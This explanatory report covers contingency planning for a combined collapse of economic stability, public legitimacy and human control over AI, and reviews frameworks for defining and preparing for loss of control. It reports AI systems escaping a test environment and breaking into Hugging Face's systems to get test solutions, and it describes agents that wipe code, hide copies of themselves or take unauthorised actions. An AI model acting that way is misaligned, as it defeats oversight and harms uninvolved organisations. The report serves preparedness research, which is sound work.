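# Contingency planning for a joint breakdown of the economy, public legitimacy and control over AI

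## What a joint breakdown means and what planning for it involves

Contingency planning means deciding before an emergency who will do what once it starts. Governments do it for floods, epidemics and power cuts, and in the past few years a small group of researchers has begun to do it for advanced AI. Most of their plans address one kind of harm at a time. In a joint breakdown, several kinds of harm happen together, and the people handling one cannot count on the rest of society working normally.

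Contingency planning for a joint breakdown assumes transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Change of that size could damage three domains that crisis planners usually take for granted. The first is economic stability, which means roughly that people can earn, pay and buy what they need. It has clearly failed when payments are unavailable and shops with full shelves cannot sell their stock. The second is social legitimacy, the public's willingness to accept the authority of institutions and follow their instructions. The sign that it has failed is people widely ignoring emergency instructions. Poor poll ratings don't show this, since someone who dislikes a government may still leave a flood zone when it tells them to. The third is technical control, meaning human control over AI systems, and the clearest sign of its failure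 is an AI system that its own operator cannot stop.

A joint breakdown is failure in all three domains within a period too short to repair one before the next fails. The length of that period depends on how long repairs take. Engineers might restore a payment network in days, but public trust can take years to rebuild, and so can the skills of staff who have long left the work to software. Three failures spread over several years can therefore still be joint if nobody has repaired the first by the time the third occurs.

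### What counts as loss of control

Technical control needs the most careful definition of the three. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that over 100 experts helped to produce, is a common reference point. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many different kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control" and getting control back is "either extremely costly or impossible". If the operator's stop command fails but the data centre can cut the power with little disruption, somebody still has control. An operator's failure to stop a system is therefore a warning sign, but it may not be loss of control in the full sense.

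The second condition is new. The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which could mean that a path is hard to find or that none exists. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds a framework on this difference. A response plan is useful if regaining control is extremely costly but possible, because people can contain the system, remove the threat and then rebuild. No response plan helps if regaining control is impossible, so the only option is to act earlier to make it possible, even if costly. Gruetzemacher's examples include power plant shutdown controls that humans operate physically, and hardware that refuses to run autonomous machines without cryptographic authorisation.

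"Impossible" also refers to control, not to the death toll. Gruetzemacher allows that such scenarios would vary in severity but expects the result to be locked in indefinitely.

This is a useful way to sort preparations, but probably a poor guide during an event, because officials would not know which branch they were on. Gruetzemacher concedes that high-confidence verification may not come quickly. Officials would have to act as if control were recoverable until they had proof that it was not.

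Other definitions set the bar elsewhere. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, going by the text in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", with no condition about how hard recovery would be. A practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect such events, complained that the term covers a "very wide spectrum"; a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails technically qualifies. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, found no common and actionable definition when they wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They sort events into three bands:

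- deviation, which causes harm below the level of national consequences;
- bounded loss of control, which is severe and difficult but possible to contain;
- strict loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent.

The upper two bands correspond roughly to "extremely costly" and "impossible". The definitions matter because two agencies using different ones could disagree about whether the emergency plan applies to the same event.

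How likely any of this is remains disputed. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as extreme as human extinction. The case for planning rests on how severe a breakdown could be and how long preparations take, so it doesn't require agreement on the odds.

### Prevention, planning, response, recovery and resilience

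Prevention, response and recovery are different jobs, though people often confuse them. Prevention means trying to stop the event from happening, for instance by testing a model before release or limiting which systems it can reach. Response is what people do while the event is under way. Recovery means restoring what the event, or the response to it, has damaged.

The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines contingency planning in its glossary entry *Contingency planning* (2017) as a management process that analyses risks and sets up arrangements in advance for a timely, effective and appropriate response. The arrangements have to name institutional roles, resources and flows of information, so a document that says only that agencies "will coordinate" does not meet the definition. Planners also have to update and exercise the arrangements regularly. Contingency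 planning is narrower than preparedness, which also covers knowledge, capacities and stockpiles, according to UNDRR's *Preparedness*.

Resilience is a property of the society that the event hits, and so it matters at every stage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes could unfold, describes it as the capacity to anticipate disruption, withstand it, recover and adapt, and asks for independent backups, alternative communications and ways for organisations to keep working when their AI systems are unavailable or unsafe. The same analysis separates prevention from resilience with a little probability theory. Let p be the probability of a given civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability that, if it happens, humanity avoids an existential outcome. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

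p × (1 − Q) + r

where r is the probability of reaching such an outcome without that catastrophe. Prevention lowers p and resilience raises Q. With invented numbers, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 50 per cent chance of coming through it give a first term of 5 per cent. Halving p brings that to 2.5 per cent, and so does raising Q to 75 per cent. A joint breakdown could be much smaller than the catastrophes in that analysis, but the arithmetic carries over: a society that has done all it can on prevention can still cut its risk by getting better at surviving failure. Neither effort touches r, which potentially includes gradual and permanent disempowerment, and which comes back below as the slow kind of breakdown.

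Gruetzemacher adds a less obvious reason to invest in resilience. Stopping an AI system might mean shutting down networks or power, and officials will hesitate if they expect the shutdown to kill people. Secure supplies of food and medicine reduce the expected deaths and so make leaders more willing to give the order in time. Economic preparation is therefore part of planning for technical control, and a plan that covers only the AI system would leave it out.

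### The incident cycle in an ordinary case

Computer security teams already have a standard cycle for handling incidents. Gruetzemacher uses as a reference the version in a 2012 guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which starts with preparation, moves through detection and analysis to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. The 2025 ransomware attack on the US state of Nevada (ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the victim pays) shows how the cycle works in an incident that isn't an AI emergency.

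*Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident* (Meny, 2025) reports that the state had incident playbooks, agreements with outside vendors and insurance in place before the attack.

A Nevada state employee mistakenly downloaded the malicious software as early as May, but the state did not discover the attack until August, according to AP's *Nevada ransomware attack started months before it was discovered, per report*.

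Containing an attack like this generally means isolating affected machines to stop the damage from spreading, and services suffer while those machines are isolated. On 25 August, the Nevada Governor's Office told residents in *State Of Nevada Adjusts In-Person Services Today While Network Recovery Continues* (2025) that state offices would pause in-person services, that websites and phone lines might be slow or unavailable, and that 911 call-taking still worked. Residents could not get driving licences, employers could not run background checks on new hires, and state workers went on paid leave.

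Recovery took 28 days and cost at least $1.5 million, which insurance covered. Nevada paid no ransom and got back about 90 per cent of the affected data. The state published an after-action report on 5 November.

By the standards of such attacks, this looks like a decent result. But it depended heavily on things outside the state's network that still worked. Vendors could come and expect payment, the insurer was solvent, and residents could read a notice from the governor's office and had little reason to doubt it. A joint breakdown removes these supports. The playbook would be the same, but the vendor might be dealing with its own failed systems, the bank transfer might not go through, and much of the public might think the notice was fake.

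AI complicates containment. Gruetzemacher adds a verification step after detection and insists on removing the threat before restoring services, because an AI system that has hidden copies of itself could restart as soon as the network returns.

### Breakdown over days and breakdown over years

The attack on Nevada's state network began in May, but residents did not feel its effects until August. The start of a crisis is much more uncertain for AI, where a breakdown could unfold over days or years. Disaster policy already recognises both speeds, since the targets in the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) apply to both sudden and slow-onset disasters.

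Gruetzemacher gives an example of each. In a "cascade event", modelled on the financial flash crash, several AI systems set off a feedback loop that outpaces human oversight, although none of them is pursuing a strategy. In "slow capture", humans lose control over years, without any machine seizing it, as one sector after another comes to depend on AI, people lose the competence to do the work themselves and oversight weakens. Other writers call a similar process gradual disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues more generally that humans can lose control through AI disruption alone, without AI gaining it.

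A sudden breakdown leaves no time to pass a law, buy equipment or negotiate with another government, so in practice officials can use only what they have authorised, stocked and practised beforehand. Some of the response may have to be automatic, using circuit breakers. These are quickly reversible halts that start when a measured limit is passed, like the ones that stop trading on a falling stock market.

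A slow breakdown leaves plenty of time for legislation, but no single day looks like an emergency. A plan for it therefore needs fixed dates and regular measurements, such as a yearly test of whether a hospital or a grid control room can still run without its AI systems. It also needs someone who is required to act on a bad result. Emergency powers are the wrong tool because they are meant to lapse, and the problem would outlast them.

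Gruetzemacher's framework seems weakest on slow capture. It classifies over-dependence on AI as accidental loss of control and recommends circuit breakers for accidental cases. But circuit breakers respond to sudden changes, and slow capture happens too gradually to trigger them.

A slow breakdown can also undermine the plan for a sudden one, which relies on being able to switch AI systems off. Each year of deeper dependence makes a shutdown more damaging. The legal power to order one may still exist when the damage would be too great for any minister to use it. A government that prepares only for a sudden breakdown may therefore find that its plan has gradually become unusable.

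Published work mostly leans towards the sudden case. Bengio and colleagues limit their section on loss of control to "active" scenarios, in which AI systems themselves undermine control, and discuss over-reliance largely in a separate section on human autonomy. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) prefer scenarios with clear trigger events, and acknowledge that their collection of scenarios fits a "Take-off" future better than a "Slow Burn" one. On their reading, Britain's official risk register has the opposite bias, because it treats AI as a chronic driver of other risks and not as an acute risk in its own right.

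### How far existing plans reach

Plans for loss of control are the most developed part of the AI-specific work, but they are still at an early stage. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined whether the US federal government could detect and respond to three emergencies: an AI system escaping human control, the theft of a powerful model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), and the use of a public model to develop biological weapons. They warned that AI risks could cascade across departmental boundaries and asked for a clearer division of responsibilities. None of their scenarios starts from a failing economy or a public that has stopped listening to the government.

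A year later, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that governments and other stakeholders still had no common framework for analysing such incidents and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in August 2026, judged that preparedness work so far had addressed single threats or hand-picked scenarios. Their own broader method covers power concentration, loss of control, and AI-enabled biological and cyber threats, but it has no class for economic threats either.

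Work on economic shocks and on public communication has developed separately. Finance ministries and central banks prepare for slumps and bank failures, while health agencies and emergency services plan how to warn the public. Bengio and colleagues also separate risks within a single chapter, placing loss of control among malfunctions and labour-market effects among systemic risks. That arrangement is sensible for a scientific review, but a crisis team would need to know what happens when loss of control and labour-market effects occur in the same week.

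*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, comes closest to treating the three domains together. Jackson starts from small failures that have already happened, such as AI agents leaking sensitive information or wiping a company's code, and expects such accidents to become a normal part of life. In his more adverse futures, incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains, information systems or labour markets, and job losses could escalate into a violent backlash. These futures touch all three domains, but Jackson uses them to argue that resilience gives firms and nations a competitive advantage, not to set out who does what in a crisis. A search of research preprints found no plan covering all three domains.

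## How failure in one domain spreads to the others

Failures in the three domains can coincide because one causes the next or because a single event weakens all three at once. A plan that covers only one domain tends to miss both possibilities.

Failure spreads between the domains roughly in a circle. An AI incident, or the emergency shutdown that ends it, interrupts services. Lost services and lost jobs reduce incomes, tax revenue and credit. Hardship makes people less willing to follow official instructions, especially if they blame the government for it. An uncooperative public can obstruct containment, or push ministers into a rushed shutdown that interrupts more services. There is plenty of evidence that computer incidents interrupt services, but almost none on how public non-compliance would affect AI containment.

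### An incident or a shutdown interrupts services

A failure usually takes between seconds and days to spread from one domain to another. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how a small disturbance travels along the connections between systems, grows as other systems react to it, and can push the whole network past a threshold where it changes abruptly. Her examples from outside AI are a trading error that sets off automated responses across a market and a power station failure that spreads through a grid. AI adds another route, because one system's faulty output can become another system's input.

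Ordinary cyberattacks give an idea of the cost. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) reports that the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service cost £92 million. Containing an attack can itself cause much of the interruption, as in Nevada. A deliberate AI shutdown would likewise interrupt service for anyone who relied on the system.

The closest AI case so far is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, by OpenAI's account to obtain test solutions. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* relays Hugging Face's reconstruction of roughly 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. Most attempts failed, but the agents gained administrative access to production systems.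 The failure did not spread beyond Hugging Face, which found no evidence that the agents had altered its public models, datasets or software packages. If they had, the damage could have reached everyone who downloaded the altered files.

Separate networks, manual fallbacks and circuit breakers can interrupt this kind of spread. Markets got new circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Networks and fallbacks work best when somebody notices the problem early, which can't be assumed. The Institute for Security and Technology rehearsed a loss of control at a frontier developer in April and June 2025, and its *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what current models could do.

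### How much of the economy depends on AI

The economy depends on AI in two ways, through the services that people use and through the money that companies spend on building them.

The share of people who use AI can overstate how much services depend on it. *AI as Normal Technology* cites a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours, or between 12 minutes and 1 hour 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Use has grown since, so these figures are a baseline and don't measure dependence in 2026.

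Even a current average would be a poor guide to the damage from an outage. Losing a writing assistant for an hour is a nuisance, but losing the system that screens card payments for fraud could delay every payment it has to check. A government therefore needs a list of the functions that an outage would stop and how long each can be run by hand.

People and businesses can be exposed to AI through investment without using it. If investors lost confidence after an incident, builders and chip suppliers would lose orders and lenders would face bad debts. According to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research, with backing from banks, venture capital and government agencies. Some of these companies also run the cloud computing that other businesses rent. One event could therefore hurt investors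 and interrupt services through the same few firms.

### Lost services and jobs weaken incomes, revenue and credit

These effects spread at very different speeds. An outage that closes shops costs hourly workers their pay within days, while automation takes years to displace a large share of workers. Credit can disappear in hours, because it depends on what people expect. Jedlička uses the textbook case of a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, whatever the state of its accounts beforehand. A rumour that AI has corrupted a bank's records could cause a run even if no AI incident had occurred.

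Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) note in *Gradual Disempowerment* that labour receives around 60 per cent of American GDP and that consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Most people depend on their wages to buy things, so a large fall in wages would also take customers away from businesses that AI had not directly affected. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the same idea as a flowchart that leads from widespread AI use to displaced workers, and then to people who cannot afford basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen late in this sequence, by meeting those needs.

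A flowchart is not evidence that this will happen. Bales points out that AI could raise productivity and create new tasks for people, as computers created the need for IT support. Even then, there may be a temporary slump while workers learn the skills the new tasks require. That is enough to matter for contingency planning, because a temporary slump can coincide with an AI incident too.

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to supply a growing share of tax revenue, so a government might keep its income while its citizens lost theirs, if it could tax those profits. In Kasirzadeh's fictional 2040, a universal basic income falls short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes. Income support that starts quickly could keep economic failure from spreading to the other domains, and so could guarantees that give frightened depositors no reason to rush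 to withdraw their money.

### Hardship and blame weaken compliance

Distrust usually builds over years, though a single event can expose it within days. Bales draws on two accounts of how inequality destabilises states, one by Turchin and one by Acemoglu and Johnson. In his summary, rising inequality pushes more people to compete for elite positions than there are positions. Those who lose out turn against the existing elite and find support among people whom inequality has already alienated. The resulting conflict leaves the state less able to deal with anything else.

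He adds that wealthy people can pay to avoid many harms. For example, a public hospital's shutdown matters less to someone who uses a private one. The people with the most power to act may therefore have the least reason to, and everyone else may notice this.

Governments depend on public cooperation for ordinary business. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Margaret Levi, who found that even tax collection and public order rest mostly on voluntary compliance rather than constant coercion. No police force could make a whole city follow a shutdown notice if most residents chose to ignore it.

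Hardship doesn't automatically produce disobedience. People who march for tighter AI regulation may be angry with the government and still do what it asks in an emergency. Blame probably matters more than hardship, even when it is misplaced. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay by Barak, a computer scientist with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, imagines job losses that the public blames on AI "fairly or not". Visible and fair help for the people who lose out could keep hardship from leading to disobedience before a crisis. Once a crisis began, an honest account of what went wrong would help.

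### Weak compliance obstructs containment or forces a rushed shutdown

This obstruction would take hours or days, and nobody has seen it happen with an AI system. A company might refuse to disconnect a profitable service, or employees might keep a private copy running. Residents might think a warning about a compromised payment app is fake and keep using it.

How much the public's opinion of the government affects containment of an AI system depends on how many people have to cooperate. If the system runs in a single data centre, a few engineers can cut it off, and public opinion is almost irrelevant. But if it is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, containment may need thousands of owners to act, and the best comparison is an epidemic. Barak notes that governments took steps as radical as stay-at-home orders during Covid, and that such orders could reduce a pandemic's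 spread to some extent. They could do so only if large numbers of people complied.

Hugging Face's case was one of the easier ones, because the company detected and contained the agents itself, without asking the public for anything. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, supplier restrictions kept it from defending itself with frontier models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it had to use Chinese models. Prior agreements on emergency access could remove that obstacle for companies under attack.

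A frightened public can also lead a government to shut down too much. Ministers who expect people to ignore a narrow order may choose a broad one that needs no cooperation, such as cutting the power to a whole site. That interrupts services unrelated to the incident, which starts the cycle of failures again. Ministers would be less tempted to do this if officials had already prepared and practised narrow orders.

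### What a common shock does to the odds

Failures can coincide without causing each other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each domain has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 per cent. A finance ministry could reasonably ignore a risk that occurs on average once in 8,000 years.

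Now add a common shock, for example a large cyberattack, with a 2 per cent chance of occurring each year. In a year with the shock, each domain has a 60 per cent chance of failing. To keep each domain's overall rate at 5 per cent, the chance of failure in a year without the shock, q, has to be a little lower than before:

0.05 = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × q, so q ≈ 0.0388

Assume also that the three failures are independent of each other once it is known whether the shock has occurred. The chance of all three in one year is then

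0.02 × 0.60³ + 0.98 × q³ ≈ 0.0044

or about 0.44 per cent. The joint failure has become some 35 times more likely, although no single domain has become any riskier. Three agencies that each measured only their own failure rate would see no difference between the two worlds.

Changing the assumptions shows where preparation has most effect. Each row below keeps every domain's overall rate at 5 per cent.

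| Invented assumptions | Chance of all three failing in a year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| No common shock | 0.0125% | 8,000 years |
| 2% shock, each domain then fails with 60% probability | 0.44% | 230 years |
| 1% shock, each domain then fails with 60% probability | 0.22% | 445 years |
| 2% shock, each domain then fails with 30% probability | 0.063% | 1,600 years |

Halving the frequency of the shock roughly halves the joint risk, but halving each domain's vulnerability to it cuts the joint risk by a factor of about seven, because the three domains' probabilities of failure are multiplied together. This favours making the domains less dependent on shared systems, for example by ensuring that a benefits office can still pay people when the incident knocks out a cloud provider. The calculation leaves out causal links between the domains, which would raise the joint risk further.

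### Damage that accumulates

Kasirzadeh's main argument is about this kind of vulnerability. She contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until a further event causes an unrecoverable collapse. Even a modest event can be catastrophic at that point because of the earlier damage.

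She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media has polluted public debate, and surveillance has eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, the economic losses lead to riots, and existing distrust makes it harder to restore order. Countries absorbed in their own crises fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

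This is close to the circle of links above, except that each link has weakened in advance. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as Covid showed. Covid's disruption did spread worldwide quickly, but most of the systems it hit recovered, so it is weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent.

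Bales argues more cautiously for a similar conclusion. He claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that together they will be much worse than the sum of each alone, and that the result could be an existential catastrophe. He doesn't rely on superintelligence, and he assumes that power stays divided among many human institutions, that change remains slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit.

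Bales's most useful claim for planners is that some harms reduce society's general capacity to respond, and so make every other harm worse. His examples include unrest, insulated elites who fail to act, institutions that run out of staff and attention, as Britain's health system did at the peaks of Covid, and a public with too little reliable information to agree on what is happening. Repeated disasters can also cause fatigue and defeatism, so that people stop using even the resources they have.

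Bales concedes that interactions can also reduce harm. For example, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents worse ones. He sets such cases aside because he is interested in how things could go badly wrong, so his argument shows that a catastrophe of this kind is plausible but not how likely it is.

### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests largely because they need human participation. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them productive. If AI does the work and generates the revenue, that reason weakens, much as it does in "rentier states" that depend on oil income. Voting might continue but have less and less effect.

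People also can't count on one system to correct another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but citizens now depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this a shifted burden. Income support in a contingency plan would steady a society in a sudden crisis, but it could weaken people's influence over their government if it became permanent.

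Gradual disempowerment is also harder to notice than a joint breakdown. GDP might grow quickly while shops stay full and crime falls. Compliance could even be high, because AI-run security forces would leave people little choice. People could lose most of their means to respond before any sign of failure appears in the three domains. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

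Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, models only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies push back, and he expects conflict over AI to slow, redirect or reverse its spread. The criticism has force but is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that economic pressure would also shape the politics and culture through which people might resist. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk includes partial recoveries. Jedlička's more valuable point is that resistance can itself be disruptive. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in social life that people cause because they expect advanced AI to arrive, whether or not it does.

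### Crises with no single cause

Barak calls his version of the story a "hot mess", and guesses that if the transition to advanced AI goes badly, it will go this way. It begins with job losses and souring public opinion. Data-centre construction slows, computing power becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients, which widens inequality. Then a terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from general release. The best systems now run only inside AI companies and national security agencies, where outsiders cannot see them, and a few take unauthorised actions in the outside world. China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

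Almost every step is someone's response to the one before. The restriction on new models reduces outside scrutiny and helps start the race, though a planner might count it as containment. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, so he offers this as one possible path, not a forecast.

Some AI safety researchers describe a similar scenario for the period when AI becomes able to do most research by itself. In it, companies, governments and armed forces each follow sensible local incentives, small failures are never bad enough to justify drastic action, and every problem gets worse at the same time. This implies that nobody can say in advance which domain will fail first. Planners therefore have reason to prepare capacities that are useful across many sequences of events, and to be suspicious of any plan that depends on one particular sequence.

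### The case that AI is normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest challenge to all these accounts in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before the productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Organisations have even more reason to go slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A widely sold hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in use.

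If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, automation will take long enough to reduce incomes that schools, tax systems and labour laws can adapt. Critical services would not depend on AI until it had proved itself in less critical ones. Responding directly to Kasirzadeh, they agree that accumulating risks are extremely serious but think they are unlikely to be existential. This disagreement matters less for contingency planning, because a joint breakdown can be a disaster without threatening human survival. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend resilience as the main policy, and the arguments of Bales and Kasirzadeh support the same choice.

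They have not changed their minds since. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 titled "Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't". A critic replies in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a technology with gradual effects can still be different in kind from earlier ones. That seems logically correct, but it does not refute the practical claim, because slow change of any kind gives institutions more time.

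The Hugging Face attack is a better test, with mixed results. Institutions did much of what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Hugging Face found the intruder, contained it and told the public on 16 July, and Nvidia, the chip maker, later launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share defensive tools. But Hugging Face first reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was behind it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). It found out because OpenAI came forward.

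The attack is harder to reconcile with another part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They hold that risks arise mainly when organisations deploy AI, and much less while developers are building it, which is why they find slow adoption reassuring. These agents did their damage during a developer's test, so no hospital or bank had to adopt them first. Slow adoption would delay mass job losses and limit how many services an outage could interrupt, but it would do little to prevent an incident like this, and nothing to stop a bank run started by a rumour about one.

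Narayanan and Kapoor say it would count against their view if AI spread through consequential tasks too fast for regulators to intervene. A planner can use that adoption rate to judge how much time remains before an AI outage would also take down essential services. The rate does not help predict when the next incident will arise from a developer's own tests.

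## Choosing scenarios and deriving what governments must be able to do

Planners can't know which domain will fail first, but they still have to decide what to buy, whom to train and which powers to ask for. Governments usually decide by listing risks, estimating how likely and how damaging each is, and preparing for those that score highest. Mengesha and colleagues call this "predict-then-act" and argue that it fails for advanced AI because nobody can estimate the likelihoods well enough. They ask instead what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises.

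### Why ranking by likelihood fails

Britain's National Security Risk Assessment is a good example of the usual method. The assessment is classified, but the UK Government publishes a version of it as the *National Risk Register 2026*. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, a 2021 House of Lords committee report, describes how the 2019 assessment handled about 130 risks. Officials scored each one from one to five for both likelihood and impact, with every extra point meaning a tenfold increase. The scores were for a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a subjective judgement that fell somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

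Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, told the committee that the assessment left out emerging risks more than two years away and anything less likely than once in 100,000 years. According to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), officials now apply the two-year limit only to malicious threats, such as cyberattacks, and use five years for everything else. Mengesha and colleagues still present both original limits as current, but they rely on sources from 2018 and 2021, so the likelihood limit may have changed too.

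Even five years is short for a risk that keeps growing. Suppose a disaster has a 0.01 per cent chance of happening this year, and the chance doubles every year. Over two years the total is about 0.03 per cent, which falls in the register's lowest band (under 0.2 per cent). Over five years it is about 0.3 per cent, one band higher, and over ten years it is about 10 per cent. Lord Rees made this point about engineered pandemics and massive cyberattacks in a Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), and suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead.

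A likelihood floor has a different problem, because it needs a trustworthy estimate. Three experts might put the yearly chance of some AI disaster at 1 in 1,000, 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 10 million. The middle estimate is below the floor, so using it would drop the risk from the list, but the average is about 1 in 3,000, more than 30 times the floor. Whether the government prepares at all would then depend on how an official combines three guesses. Hilton similarly objects that the floor forces officials to exclude risks because of very speculative numbers.

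The impact scale also gave its top score to any risk that could kill more than 1,000 people or cost more than £10 billion. Hilton estimated that Covid would have scored seven or eight if the scale had continued. A joint breakdown could therefore get the same score as a disaster a hundred times smaller.

A further obstacle for AI is that the register treats it as a chronic (slow-acting) risk. In reply to a February 2026 parliamentary question about whether the next register would include AI loss of control, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) pointed to that classification in *Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 guide keeps the classification. It requires departments to show how chronic risks could worsen sudden emergencies, but none of the new entries it describes is about an AI system that its operator cannot stop.

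### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when experts can't agree on probabilities. Researchers at RAND, who set it out in 2003, looked for a plan that would do acceptably in many possible futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

To assess a proposed power to order a data centre to disconnect an AI system, for example, planners begin by varying the scenarios as widely as they can. The system might run in one British data centre, in data centres across several countries, or as an open-weight model on thousands of private machines. Hospitals might or might not depend on the same data centre.

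The planners then test the power against all of these scenarios, including the ones they think unlikely, to find the conditions in which it fails. The power has no legal force abroad and achieves little against private machines. Where hospitals depend on the data centre, using the power works but could kill patients. Each failure suggests a change to the plan, such as an agreement with another government or backup systems for the hospitals. The planners then test the changed plan against all the scenarios again.

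Finally, the plan includes triggers for revision. For example, officials have to reopen it if the share of hospitals that cannot work without a particular cloud provider rises above an agreed level.

Flood planners already work like this. Hilton praises Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for managing flood risk around London. The plan can adapt to different rates of sea-level rise, so work could start without settling on one rate.

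The obvious objection is that no government can afford to prepare for everything. In the speech in which he criticised the two-year horizon, Rees asked for a more rigorous assessment of which scenarios are most probable, because resources for precautions are limited. He has a point, and robust decision making only partly answers it, because planners who give no scenario a weight still favour some threats over others by choosing which scenarios to include.

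### Turning scenarios into capabilities

Capability-based planning uses scenarios to work out what a government must be able to do. Defence and emergency agencies have used it for years, with mixed results. The United States built a list of target capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, but 12 of them involved terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that this skewed the list.

Their own method is meant to make such bias visible. They chose four classes of threat and fixed three axes for each class in advance, each with two values. They then looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations in a class, and took the most severe if several fitted.

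| Threat class | First axis | Second axis | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI capability | Harm is tangible or intangible | AI has or has not begun improving itself |
| Power concentration | Someone intends the outcome or not | The actor has authority to use the AI this way or not | AI acts alone or a human approves |
| AI and biological threats | Someone intends the outcome or not | The actor has authority to use the AI this way or not | Few or many hold the AI capability |
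| AI and cyber threats | Someone intends the outcome or not | Few or many hold the AI capability | AI acts alone or a human approves |

A response capability in this method is an action paired with a target. "Contain" paired with "deployment", for instance, means cutting off AI systems that are already in use. Mengesha and colleagues list 65 such pairs. For each scenario, a rater first puts a capability through three yes-or-no gates:

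- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Would the response fail without it, because no realistic substitute exists?

The rater then scores effectiveness from one (negligible) to three (major), and side effects from one (only money and effort) to three (severe). Severe side effects last for years or fall on people who were in little danger from the crisis.

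A capability's score can depend on timing. For example, a disconnection order might be very effective before an AI system copies itself and almost useless afterwards. Raters therefore divide each scenario into stages and score each capability at the earliest stage that meets three conditions: the need exists, a government acting in good faith would know and agree that it should act, and the action could reach its target.

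A government can then apply the decision rule that fits its attitude to risk. Each rule counts the scenarios in which a capability meets certain conditions.

| Decision rule | A scenario counts if the capability... |
|---|---|
| No-regret | meets a need, is at least partly effective and has no severe side effects |
| Decisive-only | has a major effect and no severe side effects |
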